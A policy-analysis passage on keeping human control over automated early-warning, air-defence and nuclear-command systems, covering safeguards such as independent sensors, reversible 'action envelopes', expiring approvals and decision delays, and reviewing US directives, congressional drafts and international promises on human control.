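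*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) describes when cyber conflict could precede or accelerate a war. Cyber weapons seem most useful in a surprise attack, so leaders who think war is likely anyway are tempted to use them early. As crises become more frequent, states also become less willing to treat cyber attacks as a way to relieve tension. An automated cyber defence tuned in calm years could therefore meet a much stronger response in a crisis, when war may seem more likely and crises may have become more frequent.

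Suppose that a program defending one country's military network detects an intrusion and disables the computers it seems to come from. The program's designers did not know that those computers also carry data from an early-warning radar. The other side's officers see the radar go silent during a crisis and treat the loss as a sign of attack, as NORAD was prepared to do. The intrusion and the response might take seconds, but the officers would then have to assess a nuclear warning with one fewer sensor to check it against. Technicians could restore the computers, but perhaps not before the officers had to decide.

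No publicly known incident has followed this path, and each step could fail. The radar might have a second line, the officers might learn about the cyber attack in time, or the disabled computers might have nothing to do with warning. But this version of the argument requires only that a fast exchange elsewhere disturb the slower nuclear system, not that missiles move as fast as trades.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, study smaller wars that could draw in great powers. They credit the containment of such wars during the Cold War to communication between the superpowers, decision times measured in hours, loose ties between patrons and the forces they backed, and shared knowledge of nuclear red lines. They expect AI to shorten decision times and weaken some of these restraints, though they accept that it could also help governments manage crises.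 Their judgements are qualitative, and they caution that they are judging how likely a change is, not how large it would be. Size matters in this section's model because a small increase in both response factors has little effect when they are at 0.8, but can turn a fading alarm into a growing one when they are just below 1.

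## Safeguards and promises of human control

A government can make its own response to a false alarm slower or weaker without a rival's agreement. It can require better evidence before acting, approve in advance only the steps it can reverse, or give reviewers more time. Each measure prevents a particular kind of mistake but makes some real attacks harder to answer. Governments have also promised to keep people in control of weapons, but most of the nuclear promises cover only the decision to launch, not the threat labels and alerts that come before it.

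### Independent sensors, independent judges

Requiring a second sensor to confirm a warning keeps a fault in one sensor from setting off a response. Confirmation takes time that a president facing a submarine-launched missile may not have. The check also fails if both sensors share a fault or detect a real launch that is not part of an attack.

The protection an independent check gives can be partly measured. Standards for checking software usually treat a check as independent if a different team or company carries it out. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software security, Ghanem (2026) proposes measuring independence directly by comparing how often a checker misses the builder's own flaws with how often it misses flaws planted by someone else. A ratio of 1 means the builder and checker fail independently, and a higher ratio means they tend to make the same mistakes.

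The equivalent ratio for sensors is the second sensor's false-alarm rate when the first has just given a false alarm, divided by the second's usual false-alarm rate. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, a second sensor that repeated one in ten of the first one's false alarms, instead of one in a hundred, would have a ratio of 10. That made a second alarm far less convincing. Among 300 false alarms from the first sensor, an independent second sensor should repeat about 3 and one with a ratio of 10 about 30, so testers could tell them apart using ordinary, low-level alarms.

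The result might not carry over to the alarms that matter most. The false warnings of mass attack in 1979 and 1980 came from computers and communications equipment. Two sensors could have a ratio close to 1 on sunlit clouds and still send their data through the same faulty chip. Ghanem also advises repeating the measurement after every software update, which would matter for any warning system that engineers regularly retrain.

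In 1980, Hart and Goldwater recommended separating the people who assess an attack from those who respond to it. An officer whose bombers will be destroyed on the runway if he is slow has a reason to accept weak evidence. On 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command started its aircraft engines after NORAD had told it that there was no sign of a launch. That response was reversible, and the command had grounds for caution, but acting despite such an assessment would be dangerous with more serious responses.

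Separation requires a working communications link between the two groups and enough time to use it. Nuclear forces with several command posts can usually meet both conditions, but a Patriot battery often cannot. Requiring an Air Force controller to approve every shot could therefore have left the battery defenceless against a real missile.

The assessors also have to form their own view. Ghanem points out that a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict first is no longer fully independent of it, and he recommends recording a judgement before the verdict appears. This may be worth trying in air defence, because on the night Lieutenant White died, each report of a missile made the operators at the other posts more confident. But Ghanem presents the idea as a hypothesis, and he draws on experiments on programmers and decision aids. Recording a judgement first would also take seconds that a crew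 may not have.

### Approving only what can be undone

Some cyber attacks move too fast for a person to approve each countermeasure. Ghanem proposes an "action envelope", in which an accountable person decides in advance which actions the software may take by itself and within what limits. Every action inside the envelope must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. The software might, for example, block a suspicious address for an hour. People check a sample of its actions afterwards. The software needs approval before it takes any action outside the envelope, even when there is no time to wait for it. Only a person may change the envelope.

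This rule prevents a mistaken label from causing permanent harm. A military version would allow starting bomber engines, and sending up an airborne command post as long as a recall order could reach it. It would not allow firing an interceptor or launching a nuclear missile.

Applied literally, the rule would leave a base undefended whenever a missile arrived faster than a person could review it. But Ghanem's detailed criteria also allow software to act when there is too little time for review, if a check independent of the software can confirm that the action is right. Under these criteria, a battery with reliable IFF and a link to other radars might qualify to fire automatically. The battery that shot down the Tornado would not, because it had neither the Mode 1 codes nor the wider air picture. This condition is sensible but has a harsh result, because an isolated battery may also be the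 one that most needs to defend itself. Ghanem wrote his criteria for software and says that physical systems, where many actions are irreversible, need separate treatment.

Commanders can recall bombers, but they cannot undo a rival's response to detecting them, a problem that mostly does not arise when software blocks an internet address. An envelope for military alerts would therefore need to limit how much a rival can see. Ghanem's envelopes limit how many actions the software may take in a given time. A similar cap on how many aircraft may take off without a fresh decision would keep a false alarm from looking like a mass departure, but it would also leave more bombers on the ground in a real attack.

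### Approvals that expire

An approval can outlast the situation that justified it. An expiry date would have forced somebody to reread the pre-1968 American orders for a full strike on both the Soviet Union and China. Expiry dates also reduce exposure to false alarms. If false alarms occur at a steady rate, leaving an authority meant for a three-day crisis in force for a year exposes it to about 120 times as many.

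An approval that expires may lapse during an attack. This is most serious for pre-delegation, because a commander needs the authority when headquarters can no longer renew it. Overlapping renewals would help. If headquarters renewed a seven-day approval every day, a commander who lost contact would still have at least six days of authority left. An enemy could jam the renewals until the approval lapsed, but that would take about a week, giving the government plenty of warning and time to find another channel.

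The response itself can also expire, as Ghanem's temporary blocks do. Bomber crews could shut down their engines after a set time unless someone ordered them to keep the engines running. On 6 June 1980, Strategic Air Command kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the conference had closed. A ten-minute default would have ended the alert sooner, but in a real attack officers would have had to remember one more order.

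### Five seconds and the Tornado's minute

*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an essay from the American policy group ARI, proposes a delay of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the resulting attack, to prevent reflexive approvals.

ARI based its five-second minimum mainly on studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers could not build even minimal awareness of the road. Their understanding kept improving until about seven seconds, then levelled off. The upper limit came from research on combat identification, which found that people identified targets significantly worse when position updates were about ten seconds late. ARI chose a minimum between these limits, with waivers for commanders who need them.

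The Tornado's loss, which ARI cites, is weak evidence for its proposed five-second minimum. The British inquiry estimated that the Patriot crew had about a minute. Even if they had less than ten seconds, as ARI writes, they could have waited five and still fired. ARI accepts that the case does not prove its rule would have prevented the deaths.

The exemptions are a more serious problem. ARI would exclude systems that engage incoming munitions, since those may leave only seconds or less to respond. But the computer had labelled both the Tornado and Lieutenant White's F/A-18 as missiles, so the proposal would have exempted both engagements from the five-second hold meant for checking such labels. The hold might have been useful in White's case, because the interceptors left before anyone had checked the flight data.

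It would be better to base the exemption on the time left. In the earlier example, an object 60 seconds from a base left the crew 35 seconds, enough for a five-second hold. An object 28 seconds away would leave only three seconds, so the hold should not apply. Distance and speed also come from sensors and can be wrong if the track is false, but a mistaken label alone could not remove the hold.

Five seconds would still be too short for most useful checks. A driver who looks up sees the road, but a Patriot operator sees a symbol and may have to query it, open the flight data or call another unit. Ghanem compares the decision window with the time a competent person needs for that decision, which is a better way to set a minimum than using one number for every weapon. He also suggests tests of whether people use the time they have. Supervisors can plant faults and count how many the reviewers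 catch, or compare how often operators overrule the machine with how often it is known to be wrong. An operator who never overrules a fallible machine is probably not reviewing its output. The crew of the Gettysburg had enough time and did not use it, so they needed this kind of test more than a longer window.

### More time for a president

In their study for Congress, Chambers and colleagues looked for ways to relieve time pressure on nuclear decisions. They stress that extra minutes are only a means to better decisions, since leaders can also make mistakes because of bad assumptions or groupthink.

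Some of their options would start the work earlier, as intelligence that an attack may be coming could prompt officials to prepare responses before any sensor detects a missile. A conference would then begin with some preparation done, but expecting an attack also makes a single alarm look more convincing, as in the Bayes' rule example. Commanders would be wise to use such intelligence to bring advisers together sooner, but not to accept weaker evidence for a launch.

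Other options would make better use of the minutes available. Chambers and colleagues suggest a crisis handbook adapted to each president, displays that supplement the telephone conference, more reliable connections and exercises for the senior advisers. They add that the conference should not be structured in a way that pushes the president to decide. These measures are cheap compared with new missiles. Their main drawback is that they take up the time of very busy people, and an exercise in which every alarm is real could teach them to assume that any alarm is real.

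The most valuable change may be to make waiting less dangerous. If missiles, submarines and communications can survive an attack, responding late does less harm and the threshold for launching rises. Chambers and colleagues recommend prioritising this, along with better ways to assess what an attack has hit. They also suggest more non-nuclear strike options for a limited number of situations. However, survivable forces are expensive, and dispersing them in a crisis is a visible alert measure to which a rival may respond.

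Chambers and colleagues reject the simplest remedy, giving up prompt nuclear use in some or all circumstances. They argue that the president would lose an option in an extreme situation and that adversaries and allies would know it. This objection is stronger against giving up every prompt option than against giving up launch on warning alone. Two of the three benefits they list, restoring deterrence after a nuclear strike and destroying enemy weapons before they are used, do not require launching while warheads are in the air. Only the third, using American forces before they are destroyed, requires this, but Chambers and colleagues judged those forces highly survivable.

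### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, the main American rule for conventional fire, prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, according to War on the Rocks. Even officials misread it. In 2021 an Army colonel working on drone defence said that policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes him and calls him "simply wrong".

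The 2023 edition defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an "operator", whereas the 2012 edition used the term "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the new edition also defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little practical difference.

An earlier edition of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons exempted supervised weapons from senior review if they defended crewed bases and platforms against sudden or massed attacks. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 edition extends this exemption to systems that protect uncrewed vehicles, provided the systems target equipment.

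That extension is hard to justify with the threshold formula. If a missed attack is four times as bad as a wrongful shot, firing is the better choice when the probability of a real attack is above 20%. If a missed attack would destroy only an uncrewed boat, and losing the boat is a quarter as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, the threshold rises to 80%. A system protecting an uncrewed boat should therefore need much stronger evidence, yet it gets the same exemption. The restriction to equipment would not necessarily protect a pilot either, because the computer could mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile, which counts as equipment.

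Just Security notes that the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that the wording was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation. That flexibility is reasonable for a rule that covers both slow and fast weapons, but it also means an outsider can rarely show that anyone has broken the rule.

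On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a new edition within 90 days, by early September. As of early December, no revised text appears to be public. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, also requires a review every year. It calls for AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". A system with a human on the loop could meet that definition, and so might one whose operators can only correct it after the first shot.

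Two questions about the directive's revision are directly relevant to how systems are classified. In a letter his office published, Senator Gallego asked the defence secretary how the new edition would prevent friendly fire by autonomous systems. The other question is whether to treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues. The directive's categories now depend mostly on what the weapon does. If the Pentagon accepted the paper's argument, the directive could cover software that labels a target on one computer for a weapon attached to another.

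Congress may also add rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee completed in June. Under the bill, autonomous weapons would need human supervision, a way to stop them, and records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses. These records could show how often crews catch mistakes, which nobody knows now. However, the testing office that would check the systems faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

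The draft bars AI and autonomous systems from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It omits the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The nuclear clause also would not stop software from classifying a launch as an attack.

### Promises about human control

The best-known international promise is equally narrow. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's account of their meeting. Both countries could keep that promise while software identified the attack, raised the alert and drafted the options, leaving either leader a few minutes to choose among them. The two presidents also called for caution in developing military AI, but set no rules for it.

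The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear posture review had gone further, promising a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. "Informing" could plausibly include classifying a warning. That breadth has become more relevant as the military adopts AI. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said AI was now integral to its mission, for analysing large streams of data. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association quoted this in July and warned that the speed of AI could weaken human oversight of both nuclear plans and the decisions based on them.

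The United Nations has dealt with nuclear command and autonomous weapons separately. On 6 November 2025, the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. It called for human control over those systems as well as over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The same day, the committee approved a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. This resolution urged governments to finish the elements of a possible agreement but did not itself limit conventional fire. The full Assembly adopted both resolutions the next month. The United States and Russia voted against both, and such resolutions are not binding.

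The broadest promise of human control so far may be unwritten. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and the Chinese account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

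Taken literally, Bessent's version would cover alerts and conventional fire as well as nuclear launch. But "involved" sets a low bar. People were involved in both Patriot shoot-downs, and a commander who writes a standing order is involved in every shot a battery fires under it, even years later. Without a text, nobody can say whether the leaders meant a person who approves each action, a person who can stop it, or would accept either.

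Britain wants to negotiate something more formal. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes six of the nine nuclear-armed states, but not Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. Disclosing incidents could be useful for warning systems if governments agreed to include those systems, but they may resist because each incident reveals a weakness.

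| Rule or promise | Nuclear launch decision | Classification of warnings | Alert measures | Conventional fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Left to nuclear policy | Only as part of a weapon system | No | Yes, without approval for each shot |
| Senate committee draft (2026) | Yes | Not in its nuclear clause | Not in its nuclear clause | Yes, through supervision and a way to stop the weapon |
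| US nuclear posture review (2022) | Yes | Probably, as "informing" | Unclear | No |
| Biden–Xi statement (2024) | Yes | No | No | No |
| UN resolution on nuclear command (2025) | Yes | Probably | Unclear | No |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons (2025) | No | No | No | Urges work towards an agreement |
| Shenzhen talks, by Bessent's account (2026) | Yes | Unclear | Probably | Yes |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

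### Promises nobody can check

There is a reasonable case for broad promises. Rivals can agree on a general principle much sooner than on software standards, and the principle does not go out of date with each new model. A public promise gives officers and engineers grounds to object when someone proposes to automate a step. It may also reassure the other side. A government that believes its rival has no automatic launch system has less reason to fear a strike caused by a computer error, and so less reason to strike first.

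That reassurance depends on a rival believing it, and there is little in software for a rival to inspect. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare AI with the missiles covered by a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, and could do so by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Experts on both sides could check the result against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for AI, because research into the inner workings of neural networks has not produced evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

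Even full access might not be enough to verify human control. Engineers could change the software after the inspectors left. An inspector who watched an officer press a button would still not know whether the officer had judged the event or accepted what the screen showed.

This criticism applies much more strongly to promises about who decides than to physical measures that allow more time to decide. A state that stores its warheads away from its missiles cannot launch them within minutes, whatever its software does, and inspectors can count the stored warheads. However, the state risks losing some weapons in a surprise attack, and moving the warheads back to the missiles in a crisis would visibly raise its alert level.

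Fujimoto and Benz also discuss confidence-building measures, which rely on openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. Advance notice of missile tests is an older example, and it directly helps radar crews classify a launch. The notice works only if it reaches the crew, which did not happen with the Norwegian rocket of 1995.

A government can also examine its own systems without any agreement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) calls on every nuclear-armed state to hold regular, independent reviews of how its nuclear and related systems might lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It argues that keeping a human in charge of the launch is not enough if AI has shaped the intelligence, warnings and options that person receives, or has left too little time to question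 them. It also warns that earlier reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, assumptions that may not hold for AI.

Reviews of this kind cover the steps that most of the promises leave out. A reviewer in 1961 could have asked whether Strategic Air Command's separate telephone lines ran through the same building. One in 1979 could have asked why NORAD's routine test messages had the same format as a report of an attack. Today's reviewers could trace which sensors feed a merged display, or look for standing orders that nobody has reread since the threat changed. They would need access to some of a state's most closely guarded systems and enough independence to criticise them. Their findings would mostly remain secret, so a rival might learn that a review had taken place but not whether anyone had fixed the problems it identified.
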